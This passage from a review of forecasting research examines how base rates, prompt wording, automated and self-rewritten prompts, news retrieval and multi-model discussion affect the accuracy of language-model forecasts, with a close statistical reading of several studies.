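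In the first year, another group learned to build scenarios. They practised challenging assumptions, identifying causes and considering best and worst cases, with no instruction in comparison classes. Their scores improved by 11%, about the same as with probability training. Mellers and colleagues found a small but significant advantage for probability training in a larger sample that included people who worked in teams or saw other people's forecasts. But the probability module also included lessons on averaging and bias, so that advantage can't be attributed to comparison classes alone.

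More direct evidence comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters could tick boxes for which of ten principles they had used. They ticked comparison classes in 580 of 6,714 explanations. These forecasts were more accurate than the others, and no other principle was significantly associated with better scores. Chang and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, but more skilled forecasters may have been more likely to tick that box. Such comparisons can mislead. For example, forecasters who reported a post-mortem, a review of what went wrong, had worse scores, probably because people hold post-mortems after bad forecasts.

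Training also led forecasters to return to questions more often in the third year, when they made an average of 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for the untrained group. Some of that year's gain may therefore have come from keeping up with the news. For the first two years, however, Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they accounted for the timing and number of forecasts.

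The training came before people made their forecasts, so the tournament did not test a base rate as a second-look request.

### When several classes fit the same case

The main objection to the outside view is that every case belongs to many classes. A new novel belongs with other books by the same author, books on the same topic and novels in general. The broadest class has the most data but includes books very different from this one, while the narrowest may contain only two or three books. Each class can have a different average, and the procedure includes no rule for choosing the right one.

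The budget forecast for a British bridge or tunnel can vary widely depending on which past projects it is compared with. In the 2020 data, the median overrun was 51% for six British projects and 20% for all 117 projects worldwide. To have an even chance of staying within budget, a bridge estimated at £100 million would need £151 million based on the British projects, or £120 million based on the worldwide ones.

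Oxford Global Projects recommends the worldwide figure because it considers fewer than 20 projects too few, and because the difference between British and other projects was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Six projects are too few to trust alone. But as De Reyck and colleagues point out, a test with so little data can miss a large difference, so the result doesn't show that British bridges are typical.

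One reply is to combine the classes. Suppose the planners decide that the worldwide figure should count as much as evidence from 20 British projects. The weighted average is then

(6 × 51% + 20 × 20%) / 26 = 27%

The budget becomes £127 million. As more British bridges are completed, their record would count for more. The choice of 20 is still a judgment, but the planners have stated it openly and can test other values. If a modest change in the weight reverses a decision, they know it depends on the choice of class.

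Combining reference classes, like averaging two estimates, helps less when their errors are similar. If the same few projects dominate three classes, combining them is little better than using one.

Planners can also use past cases to test which similarities matter. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed practitioners to identify six properties that make projects comparable, then tested the accuracy of the resulting classes on 52 real projects. Without such a test, a forecaster can look through several classes and keep the one that agrees with the first answer. For example, a forecaster whose first estimate was 80% may find approval rates of 60%, 70% and 82%. Reporting only the last would just restate that estimate. Choosing the classes before looking up their rates would prevent this.

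### Base rates that models recall or receive

A prompt that asks a language model to start from a base rate may or may not supply the figure. If it doesn't, the model has to recall one from its training text or make one up. A recalled rate may help if the first forecast ignored it. An invented rate only restates the model's existing impression as a statistic, and a reader can't tell which kind it is without checking. The instructions in *Forecast-Dojo* asked for a base rate without supplying one. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, prompts that mentioned base rates without supplying them brought slight gains at best.

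If the prompt does supply a figure, the model gets information it may not have had. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on 856 questions from Kalshi, a site where people bet on events. The questions were about whether a company would use a certain word in its next earnings call, where executives discuss results with investors. GPT-5.1 forecast each answer from information available a week before the call.

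In one version, the prompt included the market's probability as one more piece of context. In another, which Kim and colleagues call market-conditioned prompting, the model had to start from that probability and update it using the text. The text was the company's previous call and up to 100 news items.

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Model with no text or market probability | 0.2635 |
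| Model with news | 0.2372 |
| Model with the previous call | 0.2038 |
| Model with both texts | 0.1991 |
| Both texts, with the market probability as context | 0.1674 |
| Both texts, with the market probability as the starting point | 0.1470 |
| Market probability alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market probability, 30% updated forecast | 0.1392 |

Telling the model how to use the market probability improved the score by 0.020, although both versions of the prompt contained the same information. So wording can matter a good deal once a prompt includes a useful number. But the updated forecasts were still worse than the market probability the model started from, so if that probability counts as the first pass, the model's second pass made it worse overall.

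The model moved too far from the market probability. The scores in the table imply that it typically shifted the probability by about 12 percentage points, and that keeping about a quarter of each shift would have given the best results. Kim and colleagues' blend keeps 30%. It has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction, with the market probability in place of the class average and 0.3 in place of the correlation. The blend scored only 0.001 better than the market, which is about one standard error by a rough calculation, so the difference could easily be chance.

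Kim and colleagues suggest that the model helps most when the market's forecast is uncertain. The model and the market fell on opposite sides of 50% in 70 cases. The model was closer to the outcome in 22 of the 38 cases where the market's probability was between 50% and 70%, but in only 6 of the other 32. The 22 of 38 is close enough to an even split to be chance, but the 6 of 32 is clear evidence against overriding a confident market forecast.

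A market probability also differs from a base rate because traders have already considered the particular company and word, so the price reflects information about the specific case as well as past frequencies. That makes it a stronger starting point than most reference classes, and a model is less likely to improve on it. The details of the case should often justify a larger adjustment to an ordinary base rate.

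The previous call comes closer to distributional information, because it shows whether the company used the word last time. Without any text, the model scored worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have received. The previous call alone improved the score more than the news did. But the call also showed what the company was discussing, so the improvement may not come from the word's past use. Kim and colleagues could separate these effects by replacing the transcript with a count, such as "the company used this word in six of its last eight calls".

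The same questions could then be used to compare recalled rates with supplied ones. One prompt would ask the model to recall how often the company uses the word, a second would give it the true count, and a third would give it a false count. If the model moved as far towards the false count as towards the true one, even when the rest of the text contradicted the false count, the number would be acting as an anchor, and the model's judgments would be only as accurate as the count it was given.

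## Thirty-eight prompts tested on resolved forecasting questions

Techniques tested in separate experiments are hard to compare because the judges, questions and measures differ. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues gave the same questions to the same models with 38 different prompts and scored every forecast against what happened. Several of the prompts used techniques from the preceding sections.

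The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. One question was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of the year. Another was whether Clermont-Ferrand airport in France would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December. The models saw only the question, with no news.

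The control prompt asked for a probability and nothing else. Each of the other 37 added or changed an instruction:

- **Metacognition:** reflect on how you reached the prediction and whether you overlooked anything.
- **Self-critique:** explain your reasoning, look for errors or omissions, and correct them.
- **Pros and cons:** list reasons why the outcome is likely or unlikely.
- **Premortem:** imagine that the event has happened, then that it hasn't, and explain each result.
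- **Base rate first:** start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust for this case.
- **Frequency:** say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.
- **Step-back:** state a general principle that could guide the forecast.
- **Chain of thought:** reason step by step.
- **Re-reading:** read the question a second time.
- **Bayesian reasoning:** start with a prior probability and update it after each new piece of information.
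- **Propose-evaluate-select:** write five candidate answers, weigh them and choose the most promising.

### Two analyses of the same forecasts

For each question and model, Schoenegger and colleagues subtracted the control prompt's Brier score from the other prompt's score. They had planned two analyses of these differences in advance. The main one, a mixed-effects model, allows for possible correlation among the four models' results on the same question. The simpler one treats every difference as independent and tests whether the average differs from zero.

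| Prompt | Average difference from control (negative is better) | Estimate in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | −0.019 | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | −0.016 | −0.011 |
| Chain of thought | −0.016 | −0.011 |
| Step-back | −0.015 | −0.011 |
| Pros and cons | −0.014 | −0.009 |
| Premortem | −0.013 | −0.008 |
| Metacognition | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| Re-reading | −0.009 | −0.005 |
| Self-critique | −0.009 | −0.004 |
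| Bayesian reasoning | +0.025 | +0.030 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | +0.028 | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only Bayesian reasoning and propose-evaluate-select had a significant effect, and both made forecasts worse. In the simpler analysis, those two prompts also made forecasts worse, while three others improved them: frequency, base rate first and step-back. These three improvements remained significant after a correction for testing 37 prompts. Without a correction, about two of 37 prompts would appear significant by chance even if none had any effect.

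The main analysis seems to apply this correction twice. For the frequency prompt, the paper reports a test statistic of −2.56, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.010, but it lists the p-value as 0.128. A single correction would give that value, since the result is the third strongest of 37 (0.0104 × 37/3 = 0.128). The paper then lists a second, "adjusted" value of 0.774. One correction is enough, and even then no improvement in the main analysis is significant.

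Both columns of the table should show differences from the control, but every estimate in the main analysis is about 0.005 higher than the corresponding raw average, and the 37 estimates add up to almost exactly zero. Comparing each prompt with the average of all 37, instead of with the control, would produce this pattern. If so, the main analysis shows whether a prompt beat the average prompt, and the raw averages in the first column are the better guide to whether it beat the control.

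The simpler analysis makes that comparison, but it probably overstates the evidence because it treats the four models' results on the same question as independent. Its test statistic for the frequency prompt is 3.27, based on 370 differences. If all four models had gained or lost by the same amount on each question, there would be only about 93 independent differences, and the statistic would fall to about 1.6, which is not significant. The correct statistic is somewhere between these two values.

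### Prompts that only repeated the question

The experiment had no resampling control, because each model answered each question only once under the control prompt. The re-reading prompt comes close to one, since it only adds a second copy of the question. It improved the Brier score by 0.009, as did telling the models to take a deep breath. Overall, 25 of the 37 prompts did better than the control.

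So many small gains from such different prompts suggest a common cause. The control forecasts may have scored slightly worse by chance, which would make every other prompt look better. The control prompt also gave the models no reason to write anything before answering, so almost any extra instruction might have led them to write out more reasoning.

The metacognition and self-critique prompts, the two closest to generic reflection, gained 0.010 and 0.009. Neither did noticeably better than re-reading. The frequency prompt's advantage over re-reading was 0.010, with a standard error of roughly 0.008, so it could easily be due to chance. The base-rate-first prompt did no better than the chain-of-thought prompt, which mentions no comparison class, so any benefit from the base-rate prompt may have come from writing out some reasoning.

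### The smallest effect the experiment could detect

The main analysis estimated each prompt's effect with a standard error of about 0.0055. At that precision, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.015. After the correction for 37 tests, and given that two other prompts had already passed, a true improvement would have to be about 0.020 to have the same chance of being detected.

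Such effects are large for a forecasting prompt. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 improved the Brier score by 0.010. A prompt with a true benefit of that size would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of passing the corrected test. The lack of significant gains is good evidence against a large benefit from any of these prompts, but some could still have smaller benefits worth having.

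### More confidence without more accuracy

The prompts changed the forecasts more clearly than they improved them. Under the control prompt, forecasts were on average 13.4 percentage points from 50%. The Bayesian reasoning prompt raised this distance to 19.9 points, the largest of any prompt, and made the forecasts less accurate.

Whether a move away from 50% helps depends on its direction. For forecasts p and outcomes o, coded 0 or 1, the Brier score can be written as

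Brier score = 0.25 + average of (p − 0.5)² − average of 2(p − 0.5)(o − 0.5)

The first term is the score of a constant 50% forecast. The second is a penalty for confidence, which applies whatever the outcome. The third is a credit for direction, which is positive when forecasts tend to be on the right side of 50%. For the drug forecast of 80%, the penalty is 0.09. If the regulator approves the drug, the credit is 0.30 and the score is 0.04. If the regulator refuses, the credit is -0.30 and the score is 0.64.

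Schoenegger and colleagues report means and standard deviations, which are enough to roughly calculate both terms. The last two columns show changes from the control.

| Prompt | Average forecast | Average distance from 50%, in points | Extra cost of confidence | Extra credit for direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 | – | – |
| Frequency | 42.7% | 15.2 | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| Base rate first | 42.8% | 15.9 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
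| Chain of thought | 43.5% | 17.2 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Self-critique | 42.9% | 16.5 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | 47.0% | 17.5 | 0.015 | −0.013 |

Chain of thought and propose-evaluate-select pushed forecasts away from 50% by about the same amount but had opposite effects on accuracy. Bayesian reasoning made forecasts much more confident, but the added confidence was almost unrelated to the actual outcomes.

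The Bayesian prompt's failure is surprising because base rate first also has the model start from past frequencies and adjust. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning it requires. A model could, for example, count the same fact twice. Suppose it starts at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, and produces two reasons for optimism that each seem to double the odds. The first raises the estimate to 57% and the second to 73%. If both reasons describe the same underlying fact, the estimate should have stayed at 57%. The Bayesian prompt requires a new estimate after every piece of information, which gives the model many chances to make this mistake.

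Propose-evaluate-select may instead have failed because the model kept only one of its five forecasts, losing the benefit of averaging them. The model also wrote all five in the same reply, so the later ones could depend on the earlier ones.

A direct warning against overconfidence had little effect on the forecasts' confidence or accuracy. The average distance from 50% was 13.7 points, compared with 13.4 for the control, and the Brier score improved by only 0.004.

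### A uniform shift in the base-rate prompts

The "base rate first" prompt lowered the average forecast by 2.5 points, so part of its gain could come from a uniform shift. The size of that part depends on how many of the events happened. If 35% did, subtracting 2.5 points from every control forecast would have improved the Brier score by about 0.0045, a little over a quarter of the prompt's 0.016 gain over the control. If 45% did, the same subtraction would have made the score slightly worse.

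If lowering every forecast by the same amount explained the whole gain, only about 12% of the events could have happened. That seems unlikely for a set that included questions about whether temperatures, interest rates and other figures would rise over a week. Self-critique also lowered the average forecast by nearly the same amount as the base-rate prompt, but its gain was smaller. The base-rate prompt therefore probably did more than lower the forecasts, but there is only weak evidence that it did more than prompt some reasoning.

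### Combining the prompts

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions. Some combined the more promising prompts from the first experiment, while others came from automatic prompt writers or earlier forecasting research. The researchers also added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, to the four original models.

| Prompt | Average difference from control (negative is better) | Estimate in the main analysis |
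|---|---|---|
| All the techniques based on human research | −0.017 | −0.009 |
| Frequency and chain of thought | −0.016 | −0.008 |
| Base rate first and frequency | −0.012 | −0.004 |
| Base rate first and chain of thought | −0.007 | 0.000 |
| Reasons for no and yes, then a forecast | −0.004 | +0.003 |
| Reasons for no and yes, an initial forecast, a check, then a final forecast | −0.004 | +0.004 |
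| Odds under several imagined conditions | +0.016 | +0.023 |

No combination reliably improved accuracy. Six prompts beat the control in the simpler analysis before correction, but none did after it. In the main analysis, the only significant result was lower accuracy with a prompt written by expert forecasters. It told the model to state the odds of the event, think of two or three related statements, and work out new odds assuming each was true. As in the first experiment, the main estimates add up to almost zero, so they too seem to compare each prompt with the average prompt.

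The researchers built the combinations from prompts that had done well on these same questions, which gave the combinations an advantage, but the best one did no better than the frequency prompt had done alone. Combining base rate first with frequency lowered the average forecast to 38.4%, well below the average for either prompt alone in the first experiment, but did not improve accuracy.

The prompt closest to a second pass asked the model for reasons on both sides, an initial probability and an assessment of whether that probability was too confident or not confident enough. The model also had to consider anything it had missed, such as the base rate, before giving a final figure. A simpler prompt asked for reasons on both sides and then a forecast, with no check. Both improved on the control by 0.004. The prompts differed in other ways, but nothing in this comparison suggests that checking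 the initial forecast helped.

Schoenegger and colleagues scored only the final figure. A few prompts, such as the Bayesian one and the one about odds, asked for a starting probability, but most did not ask for a first forecast that the model could then revise. The experiments therefore show which instructions help a model make a forecast, but they are only indirect evidence of what would happen if a user asked it to think again.

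The details of the prompts also matter. The premortem prompt set its stories of success and failure a year in the future, although the questions resolved within weeks. The models also had no news to read, so they could not usefully reconsider the evidence on next week's temperature or interest rates. All six models date from 2024.

### Letting a program look for better prompts

Thirty-eight prompts are a small sample of what a person could write. Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, used an automated search to test a hundred for each of three models, and described the results in *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (2025). The search worked like selective breeding:

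1. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 25 prompts after some web research.
2. The model under test used each prompt to forecast 112 questions, with recent news supplied.
3. Gemini altered and combined the five best prompts to make 25 new ones.
4. The cycle continued until the search had tried 100 prompts.

Wilson then ran the best few prompts on 230 new questions. The control was the standard Metaculus prompt, which was already contrastive. It asked for the time left, the result if nothing changed, and scenarios leading to "no" and to "yes", one for each.

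The questions were still open, so Wilson scored the forecasts against those of the Metaculus community. For a community forecast c and a model's forecast p, the score was

100 × [c × (log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c) × (log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

This is the model's expected score if the community forecast were the true probability. A forecast of 50% always scores zero, and higher scores are better. If the community gives the drug an 80% chance of approval, a model that also forecasts 80% scores 27.8. A model that forecasts 65% scores 20.0, which is 7.8 points lower, even if it has identified a real problem with the application.

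| Model | Standard prompt | Best prompt from the search | Second-best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

The columns rank the prompts by their results on the first 112 questions. Copying the community's forecasts exactly would have scored 38.8 on the 230 new questions. The search helped the weakest model most, but only one of that model's two prompts brought a clear gain. For GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error, and for DeepSeek-R1, both prompts did worse than the standard one. GPT-4.1's prompts, which relied heavily on having one side build a case and another attack it, also helped GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini but lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

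GPT-4.1's gain did not recur in later forecasts on questions with real outcomes. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), the optimised prompt averaged 2.76 points per question and its baseline averaged 4.71, on about 350 questions in a live tournament in autumn 2025. The two tests use different scales, but the order of the prompts reversed. Possible reasons include outdated community forecasts and a difference between the questions used in the prompt search and those in the tournament. Agreement with a crowd was a poor guide to accuracy here, and agreement with security professionals may be a similarly poor guide to the accuracy of risk ratings.

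The same prompt did better in spring 2026. Metaculus ranked 65 of its own forecasting systems, and GPT-4.1 with the optimised prompt came seventh, with an average score of 6.84 (95% interval 3.10 to 10.57). It finished just ahead of one version of the newer GPT-5.2, which scored 6.47. The published top twelve has no entry for GPT-4.1 with the standard prompt, so we can't tell from it how much the wording contributed.

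Prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did worse than the standard prompt in both the original search and a second round of tests. Metaculus treats this as a small-sample observation, but it agrees with the strongest result from Schoenegger and colleagues, even though Metaculus used different questions and made news available.

Metaculus also surveyed people who had entered systems in the autumn tournament. Among the prize winners, 40% of the top 15 said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. This doesn't prove that the calculation helped, because more skilled developers may do more of everything. Still, a calculated rate can give a model new information, whereas a prompt that only mentions base rates doesn't.

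Platt scaling, a mechanical correction that rescales all forecasts with one fitted formula, had a more certain effect than the prompts. It improved the tournament systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. This equals the base-rate-first prompt's raw advantage over the control in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, though the models and questions were different.

### Letting a model rewrite its own instructions

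*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve* (Kacholia, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, tested whether models could learn from their own forecasting record. Nine models forecast 87 Metaculus questions in batches of five or ten, using news articles from before each question opened. After each batch, each model received its forecasts and reasoning, the outcomes and its Brier score. It wrote a reflection on what had gone well or badly and used it to rewrite its own forecasting prompt, whereas in the Metaculus search one model improved the instructions for another.

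This gave the models much better feedback than "reflect on your answer" does, because it identified the wrong forecasts. Kacholia then compared the first and last prompts on 49 new questions, averaging five forecasts for each.

| Model | First prompt's Brier score, batches of ten | Change with the last prompt, batches of five | Change with the last prompt, batches of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.227 | −0.002 | +0.025 |
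| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.218 | +0.014 | +0.027 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.256 | 0.000 | +0.031 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.271 | +0.010 | −0.022 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.289 | +0.050 | −0.010 |
| GPT-4o | 0.285 | +0.013 | +0.012 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.257 | +0.061 | +0.041 |
| o3-mini | 0.246 | +0.003 | +0.006 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.295 | – | +0.052 |

A positive change means worse forecasts. The last prompt did worse in 13 of the 17 comparisons and better in three, with an average loss of about 0.018. Only GPT-4o-mini's losses were statistically significant. The test was small and, for a typical model, could reliably detect only changes of about 0.05 or more, so it could have missed smaller gains or losses. All 17 comparisons used the same 49 questions, so the count of 13 is weaker evidence than it appears.

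By the end, GPT-4o-mini's rewritten prompts had raised its average forecast by 9.1 points with batches of five and 6.1 points with batches of ten. Kacholia links the model's poorer accuracy to this shift, but most of the loss in accuracy must have come from changes that differed from question to question. The average forecast had started at about 58%, and 53% of the test events happened, so a uniform rise of 9.1 points would have worsened the Brier score by only about 0.017, compared with the actual 0.061. With batches of ten, a uniform rise accounts for about 0.009 of the 0.041 loss.

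The rewritten prompts made GPT-4o-mini less accurate overall, but they improved its forecast on a question about whether Google Maps would show "Gulf of America" instead of "Gulf of Mexico" before April 2025. The model gave this a 35% chance with its first prompt and 65% with its last. Google Maps did make the change for American users, so the higher forecast cut the model's Brier score on this question from 0.4225 to 0.1225.

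Each rewrite also made the prompts about 7 or 8% longer. DeepSeek-R1 turned its prompt into a numbered "protocol" full of multipliers, decay rates and penalties, with special rules for predicting whether a president would criticise opponents in a speech. Those rules seem to come from a few training questions about a speech by Donald Trump. Most of the numbers were not based on evidence, and the model's forecasts did not improve.

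The first prompt in the thesis was almost the same as one tested by Schoenegger and colleagues, which asked for an initial forecast and then a check. It told the models to write down their forecasts before and after the check, so the saved replies contain both. On the Google Maps question, GPT-4o-mini went from 30% to 35% after its check, and DeepSeek-R1 from 15% to 20%. Both moved in the right direction, but two replies to one question are only an illustration. Researchers could measure the effect of the check by scoring the two forecasts in every saved reply separately, without running the models again.

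### Tests on newer models

Prompts that helped or harmed the models of 2024 may have different effects now, especially since current models reason at length without being told to. The nearest test on models from 2026 is in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), where models including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 predicted the results of economic experiments. The paper compared the researchers' usual prompt with one that made the model build a structured reference class from relevant literature and another that made it consider a mixture of scenarios.

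Neither alternative prompt systematically improved accuracy across the models. The researchers measured accuracy as the squared difference between the predicted and actual effects, so they tested the predictions against real results but did not test probability forecasts. Each alternative also replaced the original prompt instead of following it, so the models were still making a first forecast.

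The models may have had little to gain from a request for similar cases. On one subset of 1,380 questions from 34 papers, a simple base rate, the average effect from other papers, had an average squared error of 0.078. The ordinary forecasts of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 already had about half that error, between 0.033 and 0.041.

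## Second passes that bring in new evidence or another model

A second pass is more likely to improve a forecast if it adds something the first pass lacked. A colleague could help the forecaster who gave the drug an 80% chance by sharing a new document, such as a letter from the regulator. The colleague could also give their own estimate of 60%, or explain why they expect a refusal. Many experiments supply two of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

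### Forecasts that change during research

Chai and colleagues trained a model to research questions in stages. After each stage, it writes a summary with its evidence, its current probability and what to look up next. The program then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the question and the summary. Chai and colleagues scored the probabilities in the first and last summaries against the outcomes.

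Both training methods, PPO and GRPO, used another model to reward good research without access to the event's outcome. The table shows Brier scores for the first and last summaries. FutureX is another public test on upcoming events.

| | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 229 questions | 0.200 → 0.160 | 0.176 → 0.183 |
| FutureX, 53 questions | 0.153 → 0.133 | 0.121 → 0.116 |
| Polymarket, 126 questions | 0.177 → 0.147 | 0.187 → 0.153 |

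Forecasts improved in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, more research raised the GRPO model's average confidence in the more likely outcome from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its score became slightly worse.

One question was whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in the week of 31 August. The PPO model found a reported daily high of $189.33 and gave a 98% chance. It then read that only prices after the market's creation counted, and found when the market was created. Its forecast fell to 58%, then 47%, then 45%. The answer was no, so the revision cut the Brier score on this question from 0.960 to 0.203.

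The closer reading of the rules was a good reason to revise, but the model had also looked up a market price that favoured "no". Similarly, the GRPO model raised its forecast that a television episode would include the word "leprechaun" from 4% to 94% after learning that a central character was half-leprechaun and that traders thought "yes" was likely. In both cases, the model had new documents and other forecasters' answers, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

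Chai and colleagues also didn't run a control in which the model kept reasoning without searching. The model had already done some research before writing its first summary, so the scores don't measure the full benefit of searching.

### Fresh news compared with more time

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) provides a better control. It replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time while models forecast 330 events, searching articles and revising their answers as they went. The questions had no fixed options, so guessing correctly was much harder than on yes-or-no questions.

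GPT-5.5's final accuracy was 24.8% when new articles arrived each day and 17.9% when none did. It could revise its forecasts in both versions, so the chance to reconsider doesn't explain the difference.

When GPT-5.5 instead answered each question separately, one day before the outcome, its accuracy was 31.2%. It had no earlier forecasts to revise, which may have helped, but some of the gain may also have come from answering one question at a time.

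*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) saved search results for open questions every two days and later gave the same results to several models. On 144 questions, all five had better Brier scores with the documents than without them. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 0.260 to 0.217 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 0.300 to 0.218. Without documents, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and the market scored 0.176.

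The models' scores then stayed roughly flat as the events approached, although more than 40% of the web pages in each later collection were new. New pages can repeat old facts or omit the one that matters. Another model reviewed the forecasts furthest behind the market and attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. This model had access to the outcomes, so hindsight may have made some missing facts seem more important than they were.

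The choice of search service also changed Gemini's Brier score, by up to 0.043. The search method may matter too. *AIA Forecaster* reports that a model's Brier score on ForecastBench improved from 0.123 without news to 0.114 when the model chose its searches as it went, and that this kind of search beat fixed searches.

### When news makes forecasts worse

Karkar and Chopra found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2026) that news could make models' answers less accurate. They gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 yes-or-no questions, first without news and then with up to ten short extracts. The table shows the four models' average accuracy on 25 questions per subject.

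| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Overall, correct answers fell from 382 to 373 out of 600, which could easily be chance. GPT-5, the newest model, rose from 94 to 99 out of 150, while the other three together fell from 288 to 274 out of 450. The results for individual subjects are uncertain because each subject had only 25 questions, the same ones for all four models.

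The replies illustrate three ways in which news can mislead a model:

- **Rumours:** A model first said that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. It changed its answer after reading headlines that such a rise was likely, but the rise never came.
- **Recent events:** A model correctly doubted that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. After reading about record highs, it predicted that it would be.
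- **Drifting definitions:** Asked whether applications for MATS would open in March, a model correctly took this to be an academic programme. Search results about the Mid-America Trucking Show then led it to answer a different question.

The accuracy figures are safer to use than the Brier scores. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of geopolitical questions without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its yes-or-no answers matched its probabilities, its score could be at most 0.34, which would require 50% forecasts on every question it got right and complete certainty on every question it got wrong. Some models may have reported confidence in their own answer when the scoring expected the probability of "yes".

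The experiment also tested a weak kind of search, since every extract came from a single query. In *FutureSim*, GPT-5.5 was twice as accurate when it could search repeatedly as when it had the results of one query.

A model can also have the right document and misuse it. In *ForecastGym*, one question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All the models read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three still gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market probability was 6%.

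Models can react too little as well as too much. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested small models on 1,613 pairs of questions and news items and found that they changed their forecasts much less than human forecasters did. The comparison is with human forecasts, not outcomes, so it doesn't establish that larger changes would have been more accurate.

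### Seeing another forecaster's number

Another forecaster's number can help even without an explanation, because it may reflect facts the first forecaster doesn't know. In one version of *ForecastGym*, Gemini could see the market price and kept about half of its disagreement with the market. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but remained 0.010 worse than the market's. As in Kim and colleagues' test on earnings calls, copying the market price would have been better than adjusting it.

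Another forecaster can also be less accurate than the model taking the second look. Goel and colleagues started several models with the forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest model in their test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved these forecasts over the three months but still scored worse than if they had made no predictions, even though they were told that the forecasts were scoring badly. When they started with their own forecasts, they scored better than if they had made no predictions.

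When three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 could see only their average forecast, their answers moved closer together, even though the scoring rewarded useful disagreement. The answers were about as accurate as those of copies working alone.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an extreme form of this convergence. In its experiment, models chose songs after seeing what earlier models had chosen. In all 13 models, when social influence was strong, early choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did. Choosing a song has no correct answer, but if forecasters showed the same tendency, their agreement would be poor evidence of accuracy.

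Averaging other models' forecasts can work better than showing them to the forecaster. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed research experiments and forecast their results. An agent's own reading and search gave it no measurable advantage over a model that saw only short descriptions of the experiments. The average forecast of six such outside models scored 0.179, compared with 0.192 for the agents.

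### Hearing the reasons as well

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested whether discussion adds anything to an exchange of numbers. They used three small models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model answered alone, then the three chatted for up to ten rounds to try to agree. In two of the tests described here, each model then answered privately again.

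The first test was to estimate the number of plastic discs in photographs of a jar. The average squared error of individual answers, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell from 0.230 to 0.159. This means a typical estimate was off by a factor of about 3.0 before and about 2.5 after.

About half of this gain required no discussion. Averaging each group's three first answers gave an error of 0.195, while the answer the group agreed on in the chat had an error of 0.164. Seeing the other models' numbers also improved estimates, but significantly less than discussion did.

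Discussion among copies of a single model helped no more than averaging their first answers. These groups used the same chat procedure as the mixed groups, so extra rounds of computation alone can't explain the mixed groups' improvement. But Gemini's own averaged answers were more accurate than the answers the mixed groups agreed on, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker models moving towards a stronger one.

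In the second test, the models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Half had been accepted for a talk and half rejected. Discussion brought the ratings closer to the conference's decisions than averaging each group's first ratings did. In a smaller test on 20 papers, discussion among copies of the same model again showed no significant benefit. This time, Claude's own averaged ratings beat those of the mixed groups. This test measured agreement with reviewers, not whether the papers later proved sound or important.

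In the third test, the models forecast the 2026 football World Cup without any news. Before each round, they predicted the winners of the 12 groups or the coming knockout matches, 44 events in all. The Brier scores below are calculated from the probabilities that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues list for the market's favourite in each event.

| Forecast | Average probability for the favourite | Brier score |
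|---|---|---|
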